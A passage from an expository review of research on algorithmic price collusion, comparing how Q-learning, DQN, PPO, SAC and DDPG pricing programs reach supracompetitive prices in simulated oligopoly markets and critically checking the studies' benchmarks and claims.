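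The competitive benchmark changes when firms take turns setting prices. Firms pricing near cost earn almost nothing, so one of them loses little by jumping to a high price and letting the other undercut it. The firms then undercut each other step by step until the price gets so low that one of them jumps back up, a pattern economists call an Edgeworth price cycle. Klein uses the most competitive such cycle as the benchmark. On the seven-price grid, the lower of the two prices runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 and 0 before the cycle repeats. The joint profits in those rounds are 0.25, 0.22, 0.14, 0 and 0, which average 0.122, or 0.061 per firm, about half the per-firm monopoly profit of 0.125.

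Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. In 667 simulations, the programs ended at a fixed price, earned more than the benchmark, and each played a best reply to the other. The price was the monopoly price of 1/2 in 241 of these. Most of the remaining third ended in price cycles.

When Klein divided the price range into 24 steps instead of 6, prices typically cycled, falling in small steps and then jumping back up. Almost no run ended with both programs playing best replies. In Maskin and Tirole's 1988 theory of this game, the firms randomise over which of them makes the costly jump. But a Q-learning program that has stopped exploring always picks the same price in the same state, so the same firm jumped every time. The other firm waited for it and usually earned about the monopoly profit or more. Average profits stayed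 above the competitive benchmark, even without the fixed high price seen on the coarser grid.

The discount factor mattered as it had in the simultaneous game. Programs with a low discount factor consistently ended at the one-shot Nash outcome. With a discount factor very close to 1, the programs failed to learn properly and their profits collapsed. Giving each program its own last price as an additional input raised profits moderately, but learning took longer and the final strategies were further from best replies. Klein notes that the programs did no better than human players in an earlier laboratory version of the game.

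The two experiments show that independent Q-learning programs regularly reach prices above the competitive level in these games, whether they set prices simultaneously or in turn. Timing can still affect how much they collude. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that when programs take a rival's past prices into account, the effect of staggered updates depends on the kind of information they have.

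### Unequal memory and the spread of outcomes

In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda repeated Klein's seven-price experiment and sorted the 1,000 final outcomes into groups with similar prices. Two further sets of 1,000 runs gave the firms unequal memories, a variation that Siegieda and Zawisza had introduced in another 2026 paper. In both sets, one firm sees its rival's last price. The other firm sees nothing in one set and, in the other, both firms' last prices, which Siegieda calls two-period memory. The last row of the table gives the average price across the groups, weighted by group size.

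| Final outcome | Equal memory | Rival with no memory | Rival with two-period memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | – | 74.2% | – |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly price) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | – | 5.0% |
| Average posted price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

With equal memory, the average profit was 0.109 per firm, about three-quarters of the way from Klein's benchmark to the monopoly profit, but only a quarter of the runs reached the monopoly price. Siegieda argues that such averages hide differences that matter to customers, and the fixed prices support this. Each firm earns 0.111 whether both charge 1/3 or both charge 2/3, but twice as many customers buy at the lower price, and their total surplus (the most they would pay minus what they do pay) is four times as large.

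The cycles are a less convincing example. Posted prices in those runs average about 0.46, close to the monopoly price, and Siegieda concludes that the harm to consumers is severe. But everyone in this market buys from the cheaper firm, and the lower of the two prices averages 0.30, so customers pay slightly less on average than when both firms settle at 1/3.

Siegieda also concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. When one program has a longer memory, the share of runs reaching the monopoly price doubles and most of the cycles disappear, which fits this conclusion. In the few cycles that remain, the program with the longer memory earns 0.132 and its rival earns 0.059.

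A rival with no memory has the opposite effect on prices. Siegieda writes that prices are higher in this case than with equal memory, but the tables in the same paper show them far lower, at 0.23 against 0.42. Three-quarters of the runs end at 1/6, which is a Nash price on this grid because it is the lowest price above cost. Siegieda calls this price supracompetitive because each firm earns 0.069 at it, slightly more than the 0.061 in Klein's benchmark cycle.

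*Oligopolistyczna zmowa cenowa przy użyciu algorytmu Q-learning* (Siegieda, 2026), a conference abstract on the same simulations, reports that unequal memory also raises the share of runs that reach a Nash equilibrium. The test defined in the full paper is too weak to support this. It compares the price a program charges with the best entry in that program's own table, so a program that has stopped exploring passes automatically. Klein used a stricter test, which held the rival's policy fixed and recalculated what each price would earn against it. Many of the runs with a memoryless rival would fail that test. If such a rival always charges 1/2, the other firm could charge 1/3 and earn 0.222 in every round, instead of the 0.125 it earns by also charging 1/2. Undercutting would also earn more when both firms charge 1/3 or 2/3, so about a quarter of these runs are not equilibria.

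## Which outcomes do DQN, PPO and SAC reach, and why do studies disagree?

Tabular Q-learning programs usually settle on prices well above the competitive level. Studies disagree about programs that use neural networks instead of a table. In the same logit market, one team found that PPO earned about the Nash profit, while another researcher found a profit gain above 80%.

The broadest comparison is the 2024 experiment by Deng and colleagues, who ran each algorithm against a copy of itself 50 times in each of the three demand models. Each run lasted two million rounds for tabular Q-learning and 200,000 for the deep algorithms, and the results cover the last 10,000 rounds. Tabular Q-learning and DQN chose from fifteen prices, SAC chose from a continuous range, and PPO was tested both ways.

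They sorted the runs with two thresholds, both based on the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. A run was dispersed if the two firms' prices differed on average by more than 20% of that gap. Otherwise, it was competitive if the average price was below the Nash price plus 5% of the gap, and collusive if it was higher. In the logit market, the threshold between competitive and collusive is a price of about 1.50. Each cell below gives the percentages of competitive, collusive and dispersed runs, in that order.

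| | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO, continuous prices | PPO, fifteen prices | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard Bertrand** | 0 / 68 / 32 | 0 / 36 / 64 | 46 / 54 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| **Bertrand-Edgeworth** | 0 / 94 / 6 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| **Logit** | 0 / 52 / 48 | 38 / 62 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 12 / 80 / 8 |

Under logit demand, continuous PPO was competitive in 76% of runs, while SAC was competitive in 12% and collusive in 80%. No algorithm was ever competitive in the Bertrand-Edgeworth market. Deng and colleagues write at one point that this market allows competitive outcomes for all the deep algorithms, but their results show this pattern in the logit market instead. They conclude that PPO is less prone to collusion than the other algorithms.

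### How much of this is the price grid

A collusion threshold of 5% above the Nash price is strict when a program can choose from only fifteen prices. In standard Bertrand, the equilibrium in which both firms charge 1/14 counts as collusive, with a profit gain of 0.27. Discrete PPO's average profit gain in this market was also 0.27.

The Bertrand-Edgeworth market has a similar equilibrium one price step higher. If both firms charge 1/7, each sells 0.43 units and earns 0.061. If one firm cuts its price to 1/14 while the other stays at 1/7, it sells its full capacity of 0.6 units but earns only 0.043. If it instead raises its price to 3/14, it sells only the 0.19 units that its rival cannot supply and earns 0.040. Neither change raises its profit, and 1/7 is the only shared price on the grid for which this is true. The profit gain at this equilibrium is 0.49. DQN and discrete PPO both averaged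 0.48, and DQN's standard deviation was 0.001, so practically all of its runs had the same profit gain.

In the logit market, it is an equilibrium for both firms to charge 1.505, the first grid price above the Nash price. Undercutting by one step would lower a firm's profit from 0.2363 to 0.2362. This outcome has a profit gain of 0.12, and it again counts as collusive under the rule.

The next table compares each algorithm's average profit gain with what one-shot competition would produce on the prices available to it.

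| | Standard Bertrand | Bertrand-Edgeworth | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One-shot equilibrium, fifteen prices* | *0 or 0.27* | *0.49* | *−0.02 or 0.12* |
| **Tabular Q-learning** | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| **DQN** | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| **PPO, fifteen prices** | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| *One-shot equilibrium, continuous prices* | *0* | *0.32* | *0* |
| **PPO, continuous prices** | 0.07 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
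| **SAC** | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

By this standard, discrete PPO was competitive on average in all three markets and DQN in two of them. Continuous PPO was close to competitive everywhere. Q-learning was far above the equilibrium in every market. SAC was also clearly above it, although part of its score may come from the randomness it keeps while learning, since purely random pricing earns about 0.5 in the logit market.

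The comparison also weakens the case that PPO is unusually competitive. When both algorithms chose from the same fifteen prices, PPO and DQN had the same average profit gain in two of the three markets. Under logit demand, PPO was competitive in 20 of its 50 runs and DQN in 19. PPO's large lead in the share of competitive runs comes from its continuous version, which can meet the 5% threshold more easily.

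### The 2025 follow-up

In their 2025 paper, Deng and colleagues left out SAC and continuous PPO, cut the number of runs to 20 and halved the training time to 100,000 rounds for the deep algorithms and a million for Q-learning. Profit gains in the logit market were much as before, near 0 for PPO, about 0.1 for DQN and about 0.6 for Q-learning. In the standard Bertrand market, they were near 0 for PPO, 0.3 for DQN and 0.5 for Q-learning. In the Bertrand-Edgeworth market, they were 0.34 for PPO, 0.3 for DQN and 0.5 for Q-learning.

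Q-learning therefore still ranked above the deep algorithms, but by a smaller margin. Its profit gain fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.5 in the two markets where customers go to the cheaper seller. Deng and colleagues do not discuss the change. Shorter training may explain it, but so may other differences, such as the learning rate, and the two papers do not contain the evidence needed to tell which.

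PPO also moved toward the Nash price in a separate experiment in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), with both identical and differentiated products.

### High prices with several sellers

By contrast, *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested markets with three or five sellers, all using PPO or all using DQN, and every run ended with supracompetitive prices by the paper's benchmark. Average prices were above the monopoly price, and average profit gains exceeded 1. Sellers using PPO earned more than those using DQN.

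The design differs from a logit duopoly in several ways. Each setting had five runs of 10,000 episodes, and each episode had 365 rounds and random starting prices. A program kept its last price or moved it up or down by a small, medium or large step, rather than picking a price from a list, and prices had no fixed ceiling. Unit cost was 1. Customers followed one of two rules, or an even blend of them. Under the first, everyone bought from the cheapest seller, as in standard Bertrand competition. Under the second, which the paper calls roulette selection, a seller's share was proportional to 2 − p, so expensive sellers kept some customers.

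Schlechtinger and colleagues used 1.01 as the competitive price under both rules. For the roulette rule this is far too low. Take three sellers, and suppose that the other two charge r. With a fixed number of customers, as in the paper's profit formula, the third seller's profit is proportional to

$$\frac{(p-1)(2-p)}{(2-p)+2(2-r)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and then setting p = r gives a Nash price of 1.60, or 1.56 with five sellers. Both are above 1.50, which the paper treats as the monopoly price.

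The profits in one of the paper's examples imply a slightly different market. Three sellers charge 1.01, 1.75 and 1.75 and together earn 25.6, more than the 25 that a single-price monopolist would earn. These figures fit a market in which the lowest price determines how many people buy and the roulette rule then divides those buyers among the sellers, so one seller's low price brings in customers for the other two. One equilibrium in that market has one seller charging about 1.39 and the other two about 1.58, with a joint profit of about 31. Ordinary competition there can therefore produce a profit gain above 1, so the roulette results are not good evidence of collusion.

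The results for the first customer rule are stronger because the benchmark of 1.01 is correct for that rule. The programs' prices moved in cycles. At one point, two sellers charged 2.00 and sold nothing, while the third charged 1.50 and earned the full monopoly profit of 25. Either of the other two could have taken nearly all of that profit by charging slightly less than 1.50. Prices varied more than under the roulette rule, and profits were lower but still supracompetitive.

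### PPO with high prices in the logit duopoly

Frick offers a more direct contradiction, since his market and price range match those of the usual logit experiments. In a footnote to his work on SAC, he reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever its rival had done. (For the algorithm, he cites the 2015 paper on trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor.) He doesn't say in the footnote how he set up the program or whether prices stayed high afterwards.

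The programs might not have finished learning. Two firms with a profit gain of 0.8 charge about 1.74 and earn 0.314 each. Against a rival that always charges 1.74, the best reply is about 1.59, which earns 0.339, or 8% more. A program that keeps learning can therefore gain by cutting its price, and its rival can then gain by cutting its own. But a program that is still pricing partly at random could miss an 8% improvement for a while.

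Frick also cites a 2021 study in which Matthias Hettich replaced the Q-learning table with DQN in Calvano and colleagues' market and found that learning became faster. Deng and colleagues' DQN programs had 200,000 rounds and still earned close to the Nash profit, which is evidence against a general claim that faster learning brings faster collusion.

### DDPG and demand shocks

*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) adds deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Like SAC, DDPG trains an actor and a critic on stored rounds. Its actor returns a single price instead of a distribution, and the program explores by adding random noise to that price. DDPG lacks SAC's reward for staying unpredictable.

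They compared it with tabular Q-learning, Double DQN (which uses one network to choose the next price and another to value it) and particle swarm optimisation. Particle swarm optimisation is a search method that, in every round, tests a group of candidate prices against the rival's current price and moves them toward the most profitable ones found so far. Besides the logit market, the experiment covered a Hotelling market, in which customers prefer the nearer of two sellers, and a market with linear demand. These are the profit gains when demand was stable and each algorithm played itself.

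| | Logit | Hotelling | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tabular Q-learning** | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| **Double DQN** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| **Particle swarm** | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| **DDPG** | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

DDPG was the most collusive algorithm in all three markets. It could set prices from 0 to 2, and in the logit market most of that range lies below the Nash price. Random pricing over the whole range would lose money, so DDPG must have learned to price high. Q-learning's score is weaker evidence of what it learned, because each run lasted only 10,000 rounds. Under the paper's exploration schedule, the algorithm still picked about a quarter of its prices at random in the final 1,000 rounds, which were used to calculate the scores.

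Sravon and colleagues then added random shocks to demand, without giving the programs any information about them. Each shock was a fraction of the previous one plus new noise, and they varied the size and duration of the shocks. Their results don't support the abstract's claim that the ranking of the algorithms stayed the same. With large, lasting shocks, DDPG still had the highest profit gain in the Hotelling market, at 0.65, but it had the lowest in the logit market, at −3.53, compared with −2.81 for Double DQN.

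The logit scores fell so far because the benchmark rose. Large, lasting shocks raised the average Nash price from 1.47 to 1.91, but the programs kept charging between 1.57 and 1.67 and did not adjust to the higher demand. Customers were better off than they would have been at the new Nash price, but this doesn't show that the programs had begun to compete harder.

In the linear market, the profit gain can instead overstate collusion. Monopoly profit is only 2% higher than Nash profit, so a small change in earnings changes the profit gain a lot. With the same shocks, particle swarm's profit gain rose from 0.01 to 1.11, although its price stayed close to the Nash price, within about 5% of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

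### When the programs cannot see the rival's prices

Deng et al. and Schlechtinger et al. repeated their experiments with the rivals' prices hidden. In the 2025 paper, Deng et al. gave Q-learning programs a memory of one, two or three rounds. The programs remembered both firms' prices in one version and only their own in the other.

The programs charged supracompetitive prices when they could see both firms' prices, though less so as their memory grew. When they could see only their own prices, they stayed near the Nash price in the logit market if they remembered one or two rounds, and charged more if they remembered three.

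Longer memory also means a larger table, which makes the trend hard to interpret. A program that remembers both prices for three rounds needs about 171 million cells, but each run had only a million rounds, so it could try only a small fraction of them. A fair comparison is possible between a program that remembers both firms' last prices and one that remembers its own last two prices, because each has 3,375 cells. The first settled at supracompetitive prices and the second near the Nash price. So for Q-learning, information about the rival matters even when the table size is the same.

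For DQN and PPO, Deng and colleagues say only that hiding the rival's prices made minimal difference. Schlechtinger and colleagues found much the same from the opposite starting point. Their DQN and PPO programs went on charging high prices in similar cycles, with slightly lower profit gains and less variation between runs. Schlechtinger and colleagues suggest that a program can infer its rivals' prices from its own profits. This is possible because a seller who charges the same price twice and sells less the second time can tell that a rival has cut its price. But last round's profit was not part of the state in either experiment, so the programs could respond to such a change only through further learning.

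The two studies therefore find different price levels for deep algorithms, but both find that seeing the rival's price hardly changes that level. In both, prices varied more between Q-learning and the deep algorithms, or between one market and another.

### Different algorithms in the same market

Two firms may well buy different software. Deng and colleagues tested this first by training two Q-learning programs together for a million rounds, then freezing one and pairing it with a new DQN or PPO program. In the logit market, the frozen program kept charging about 1.80 against DQN and 1.75 against PPO. The new programs settled around 1.60 and had profit gains mostly above 1, while the frozen program's were around 0.

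The newcomer took profit from its rival, but customers still paid prices about halfway between Nash and monopoly. These prices suggest that deep reinforcement learning does not reduce the risk of collusion, contrary to Deng and colleagues' interpretation. If one firm charges 1.80 and the other 1.60, their profit gains are about −0.05 and 1.23, which average 0.59, roughly what two Q-learning programs earned together. The test also shows little about how the two algorithms would compete, because one program was frozen and could not learn to respond.

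In their second test, Deng and colleagues paired PPO with DQN but trained them in two parallel markets. PPO learned in one against a copy of DQN, and DQN learned in the other against a copy of PPO. They updated both copies to the latest versions every 1,000 rounds. They kept the algorithms apart because DQN's frequent updates might destabilise PPO, which learns in larger, less frequent steps. Real competitors would face this problem because they share a market.

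Under logit demand, results differed between the two markets. In the market where PPO learned, PPO settled near the Nash price, while DQN's price rose toward the monopoly price. In the other market, both charged similar average prices. Under standard Bertrand demand, PPO settled at around 0.4 in the market where it learned, compared with a Nash price of 0 and a monopoly price of 0.5. That price is difficult to reconcile with the abstract, which says that mixing the algorithms tends to make supracompetitive prices less likely.

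Sravon and colleagues did let different algorithms learn in one market. In the logit market without shocks, the effect depended on the pair.

| Pair (logit, stable demand) | First firm's profit gain | Second firm's profit gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Double DQN | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Q-learning and DDPG | −0.29 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Double DQN and DDPG | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
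| Q-learning and particle swarm | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Q-learning and DDPG together earned less than they would have at the Nash price, although each earned a supracompetitive profit against its own copy. Double DQN and DDPG earned as much together as they did against their own copies, but Double DQN took most of the gain. Q-learning and particle swarm earned more together than either did against its own copy. The runs were short, so these figures may describe an early stage of learning, but they do not support the idea that mixing algorithms reliably lowers prices.

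Different settings can have a similar effect to different algorithms. When Deng and colleagues paired Q-learning programs with different learning rates, the faster learner usually charged less and earned more. The difference was large when the rates were 0.5 and 0.01, and small when they were 0.5 and 0.1.

### Why the results differ

The demand model affects the outcome. When Deng and colleagues varied the market but kept the algorithms' settings the same, SAC's average profit gain ranged from 0.29 to 0.62. Part of this variation comes from the benchmarks, as the Bertrand-Edgeworth results show. Demand may also explain some of the difference between Deng and colleagues' results and those of Schlechtinger and colleagues, who used more sellers and divided customers among them differently. Demand differences cannot explain the disagreement among the logit duopoly experiments, which share the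 same basic parameters.

| Logit experiment | Algorithm | Rounds | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | PPO | About 5,000 | Above 0.80 |
| Sravon and colleagues | Double DQN | 10,000 | 0.42 |
| Sravon and colleagues | DDPG | 10,000 | 0.46 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | PPO, fifteen prices | 100,000 | Near 0 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | DQN | 100,000 | About 0.1 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | PPO, continuous | 200,000 | −0.01 |
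| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | PPO, fifteen prices | 200,000 | 0.07 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | DQN | 200,000 | 0.07 |
| Deng and colleagues, 2024 | SAC | 200,000 | 0.29 |

**Training length** is the most obvious difference. In the logit market, the high scores for PPO and DQN come from short runs and the low ones from long runs. This would make sense if the programs first settled on high prices and only later learned that undercutting is profitable. Double DQN had little chance to learn this in the runs by Sravon and colleagues. If its exploration rate fell by 0.5% per round, as the paper seems to say, it reached its minimum of 1% after about 920 rounds.

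This is still conjecture, because the short and long runs come from different teams with different settings, and no team reports how PPO's profit gain changes from round 5,000 to round 200,000 in a single run. Schlechtinger and colleagues also found high prices after 3.65 million rounds, although in a different market. A plot of one long PPO run in the logit market would do much to settle the question.

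Deng and colleagues (2024) tested PPO with both **discrete and continuous prices**. The continuous version had lower profit gains in all three markets. Most of that difference matches the gap between the discrete and continuous equilibria, so it seems to come from the price grid rather than from a change in what PPO learns. Continuous prices don't make algorithms competitive in general, since SAC and DDPG also use them and both had supracompetitive profits.

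**Price bounds** can't explain the conflict between Frick and Deng and colleagues. Both allow prices from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and the 2025 paper and Frick use the same 10% margin. Bounds may matter more in other comparisons, because even an untrained program scores high when the range lies mostly above the Nash price. None of these studies varied the bounds while keeping the rest of the experiment fixed.

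**Network size** seems unimportant, though the evidence is indirect. Deng and colleagues used two layers of 256 nodes in 2024 and two of 64 in 2025, and got similar logit results for DQN and PPO, but they also changed the training length. Schlechtinger and colleagues deliberately varied the number of nodes, along with the learning rate and the number of possible price steps, and prices stayed high. For SAC, Frick used an actor with 1,024 nodes per layer and a learning rate a hundred times higher than Deng and colleagues used, and his average profit gain was also about 0.3.

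**Tuning** may have favoured competitive results. To choose their settings in 2024, Deng and colleagues fixed one firm's price at the Nash price in the logit market and trained the other firm's program against it. They tried three learning rates and three discount factors, and selected the combination with which the program reached the Nash price fastest. (The learning rates they report for PPO and SAC, 0.00005 and 0.0003, are not among the three they say they tried.)

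Against a rival that never changes its price, a program gains nothing from patience or from coordinating on a higher price. The test therefore favors settings that quickly find the best price for a single round, and those could also be the settings least likely to produce collusion. But a firm would want a program that can find the best reply to a fixed price, and one that fails this test may charge high prices only because it learns badly. SAC was tuned the same way and was still collusive in 80% of logit runs, so the tuning didn't guarantee competitive prices. Measuring how much the tuning mattered would require repeating the experiment with settings chosen another way, such as by profit against a rival that is also learning, which none of these studies did.

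Deng and colleagues favour **exploration** as the explanation. They think Q-learning and DQN get stuck because they depend on a separate schedule of random prices, whereas PPO explores through its own random policy and can more easily move away from a high price. They did not test this by changing how much PPO explores, and their results fit it poorly. PPO and DQN did almost equally well on the same grid under logit demand, and SAC did much worse than either, even though it also explores through a random policy.

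The 2025 paper also says that DQN resists collusion because it trains on randomly chosen past rounds, which breaks up the sequence of events that Q-learning uses to lock in high prices. But SAC and DDPG train the same way and were among the more collusive algorithms. The paper also says that PPO's clipping keeps it from settling on high prices too quickly, but clipping slows a move toward low prices just as much. It cites proofs that policy-gradient methods can reach Nash equilibria, but those proofs cover narrower settings than a repeated pricing game between neural networks.

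By contrast, Schlechtinger and colleagues expect programs that explore less to collude less. They cite Waltman and Kaymak, who found that more experimentation strengthened the tendency toward high prices, but they didn't test this either. Frick attributes PPO's unconditional high prices to on-policy learning itself, because such algorithms tend to generalise worse to situations they have rarely seen. Another paper gives the same feature as the reason PPO competes.

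Experiments that vary exploration have mostly used tabular Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues found that more random exploration usually raised profits, up to a point. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites 2022 work by Asker and colleagues in which collusion between Q-learning programs gave way to competitive pricing when exploration favoured low prices. A program that often tries low prices is more likely to learn that undercutting is profitable. None of the experiments with deep algorithms has measured whether PPO learns this more reliably than DQN or SAC.

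## How quickly can a pricing algorithm learn to collude?

Two tabular Q-learning programs usually end up at high prices, but only after a very long time. In the main grid of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, sessions lasted from about 400,000 to several million rounds, and those at the midpoint of the grid averaged 850,000. If firms change their prices once an hour, 850,000 rounds take 97 years.

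Firms could change prices more often, but only within limits. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, calculates that 850,000 rounds would still take more than three years at 30 changes an hour, the most that Amazon's interface allows. He cites a 2016 study in which the average product stayed on Amazon for only 15 to 30 days. Frick adds that each round has to last long enough for customers to react and for the firm to see its profit.

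These figures overstate the delay somewhat, because prices started to rise long before the programs' policies stopped changing.

### Why Q-learning is slow

Part of the reason is the size of the table. Frick calculates that visiting each of its 3,375 cells 20 times takes 67,500 rounds, even if the program only experiments.

The rest of the delay comes from the rival's experiments. A rival that prices at random does not respond to a price cut, so a program facing it cannot learn that undercutting brings punishment. It learns to charge the same price whatever happened in the last round. The program can learn to collude only once the rival's random pricing has mostly faded.

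In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) worked out when this happens in the two-price version of the game. They considered two strategies that punish price cuts. One is the grim trigger, and the other is win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. At δ = 0.95, the grim trigger is a best reply to itself only if each firm sets its price at random less than 51.5% of the time. For win-stay, lose-shift, the limit is 29.2%.

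In their simulations, exploration fell below these limits at rounds 6,633 and 12,308. Almost no pair of programs adopted win-stay, lose-shift before round 12,308, but 41% had done so by about round 40,000. In the main case of Calvano and colleagues, exploration fades 25 times more slowly, so it would cross the same limits at about rounds 166,000 and 308,000. (The limits may be different with fifteen prices.)

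Even then, learning to collude depends partly on chance. Starting from low prices, both programs have to try the high price in the same round. The chance of this happening through random exploration is 2.1% at round 12,308 and 0.008% at round 40,000. Both also have to start choosing the high price by default at about the same time, because a program that switches alone loses profit and tends to switch back.

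Making exploration fade faster doesn't solve the problem. When den Boer and colleagues made it fade ten times faster, the share of runs ending in one of the two punishing strategies fell from 46% to 16%. At a hundred times faster, the share was 1%.

### Soft actor-critic in 50,000 rounds

Frick tested whether a more modern algorithm could learn to collude sooner. He put two SAC programs that maximise average profit into the usual logit market, with continuous prices. He ran the experiment with 100 random seeds and stopped each run after 50,000 rounds, equivalent to just under six years of hourly pricing.

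Prices fell towards the Nash price and then rose. Over the last 5,000 rounds, the average profit gain was about 30%. Individual runs ranged from 10% to 60%, and about one in ten exceeded 50%. If both firms charged the same price, a profit gain of 30% would correspond to a price of about 1.56, which is 6% above the Nash price.

This average is below both random-pricing benchmarks, Frick's 40% and the roughly 50% that den Boer and colleagues also calculate, so it is not enough to show that the programs learned to collude.

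Frick therefore also used a deviation test. He froze both policies, removed their randomness and let the prices settle for 50 rounds. He then forced one firm to make the most profitable single-round reply to its rival's last price, and compared its profit over 100 rounds with what it would have earned without the deviation. He repeated the test for each firm at five points in training.

| Rounds of training | Unprofitable deviations (95% interval) | Median gain from deviating |
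|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% (35–49%) | 0.0012% |
| 20,000 | 32% (26–39%) | 0.0042% |
| 30,000 | 29% (23–36%) | 0.0071% |
| 40,000 | 31% (24–38%) | 0.0059% |
| 50,000 | 36% (30–43%) | 0.0029% |

At 10,000 rounds, prices were still so close to the Nash price that a firm had almost nothing to gain by deviating, so the 41% is not a sign of early collusion. The later rise from 29% to 36% fits Frick's account, in which some programs learn to punish price cuts as prices go up, but the intervals overlap and the rise could be due to chance.

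Frick's abstract reports that deviations are unprofitable in 36% of simulations, but the table counts individual firms rather than simulations. High prices are mutual best replies only if neither firm gains by deviating. If the two firms' results in a simulation were independent, this would hold in about 13% of simulations. It could hold in 36% only if both firms in a simulation always had the same result.

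Frick also stresses that the profitable deviations gain very little, typically hundredths of a percent. The gains are this small mostly because they are averaged over many rounds. If both firms charge 1.56 and the rival never reacts, the best undercut raises a firm's profit by about 0.9% in one round, which is 0.009% when averaged over 100 rounds. So we would expect gains this small even without any punishment.

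The test also covers only short deviations. When Frick repeated the price cut for five rounds, 83% of the deviations that had been unprofitable were still unprofitable. These made up about 30% of all the deviations tested. He did not report results for a permanent price cut, which is the deviation most likely to reveal that a rival doesn't punish.

With three firms, the average profit gain was about 25%, and 30% of deviations were unprofitable. Learning took about as long as with two firms, and Frick did not have to adjust the exploration settings. With four firms, profit gains were lower, and it took about 100,000 rounds before a sizeable share of deviations became unprofitable.

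Some SAC runs reach raised prices with effective punishment within 50,000 rounds, but this doesn't establish a twentyfold speed-up over Q-learning, because the two time spans measure different things. Each Q-learning session had to end with 100,000 stable rounds, twice the length of Frick's entire run. The Q-learning sessions also reached far higher profits, and there is little sign that SAC would catch up with more time. Frick saw the same pattern in longer simulations, and Deng and colleagues' SAC programs averaged 29% after 200,000 rounds.

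### Earlier evidence from DQN

Hettich had already shortened the learning time by using the average-profit form of DQN. His programs used the same fifteen prices as the Q-learning experiments and trained for 100,000 rounds. Prices began to rise after about 20,000 rounds, and the profit gain over the last 5,000 rounds averaged 63% across 50 runs. His own Q-learning programs reached 67% but needed a million rounds.

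Some of the speed comes from the exploration schedule, which Hettich tied to the length of the run. By round 20,000, his DQN programs were pricing at random only 19% of the time, so each faced a fairly predictable rival. Q-learning, whose schedule was ten times longer, would reach that rate at round 200,000. If prices change hourly, 100,000 rounds still take more than 11 years, and Frick considers the improvement too small to make collusion commercially plausible.

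Hettich's 63% also conflicts with the near-competitive DQN results of Deng and colleagues, who used runs of the same length in their 2025 paper. The choice of settings may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues' 2024 tuning favoured programs that quickly found the Nash price against a fixed rival. Hettich searched over learning rates and sizes of the store of past rounds, and kept values that gave profit gains comparable to Q-learning's. With a small store, his programs stayed near the Nash price. Frick also searched over settings and found that they mainly affect how many runs pass the deviation test. How quickly DQN learns to collude may therefore depend on which outcome the person tuning it is looking for.

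Collusion became harder for DQN as the number of firms grew. The profit gain fell to 30% with three firms and below 20% with four, and disappeared with seven or more. The gain rose when Hettich gave each program the average, lowest and highest of last round's prices instead of the full list, reaching 57% with three firms. A designer who knows which information helps can therefore make collusion easier without instructing the programs to collude.

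### Learning from a rival's past prices

In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave DQN programs a memory of the last ten rounds, which is far too long for a tabular program to handle. The DQN programs settled faster than tabular ones.

Other experiments tested a newcomer entering a market with an established pricing program. The newcomer first records 4,000 rounds of past prices and profits, then keeps a separate store of the latest 400 rounds as it competes. When its profit falls, it trains more on the recent rounds. The newcomer quickly learned to exploit a rival with a fixed policy. When the rival temporarily dropped its price to just above the Nash price, the newcomer cut its own price at once and adapted again afterwards.

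The program that Grondin and colleagues tested also reached a collusive outcome quickly, but only after they had added the rival's market share to its reward. This addition directly rewards the program for not taking customers from its rival. The result is evidence that a firm that wants high prices can quickly train software to keep them high, but it is little evidence of how quickly a program rewarded only for its own profit would learn to do so.

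### Training before deployment

A firm can do some of its training offline, in a simulation. In passages that den Boer and colleagues quote, Calvano and colleagues suggest that programs trained this way could "start to collude the moment they engage in real action". They concede that the simulation may not match the real market, but conclude from a small experiment that offline training might still help.

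Den Boer and colleagues reply that pricing is unlike a board game, whose known rules let a program train on its own. A firm does not know how customers will respond to prices, and it can learn this only by selling to them. This is a good reason to doubt a simulation's accuracy, although many firms have years of sales records from which to estimate demand. The rival is a harder problem, because a program trained against a copy of itself may meet a different program in the market, and its punishments may not work there. Den Boer and colleagues cite 2022 work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when trained policies moved from the training environment to the market. Frick leaves open whether a trained SAC program could adapt quickly to a rival that starts from scratch.

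Two firms could resolve the mismatch by copying or buying the same trained software. Hettich thinks that independently developed programs are unlikely to be similar enough to collude easily, and so sees widely used third-party software as a particular risk. But firms that arrange to use the same trained program are no longer learning independently. According to Grondin and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission argued in a 2024 post that existing law can already cover such arrangements.

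### Would a firm choose such an algorithm?

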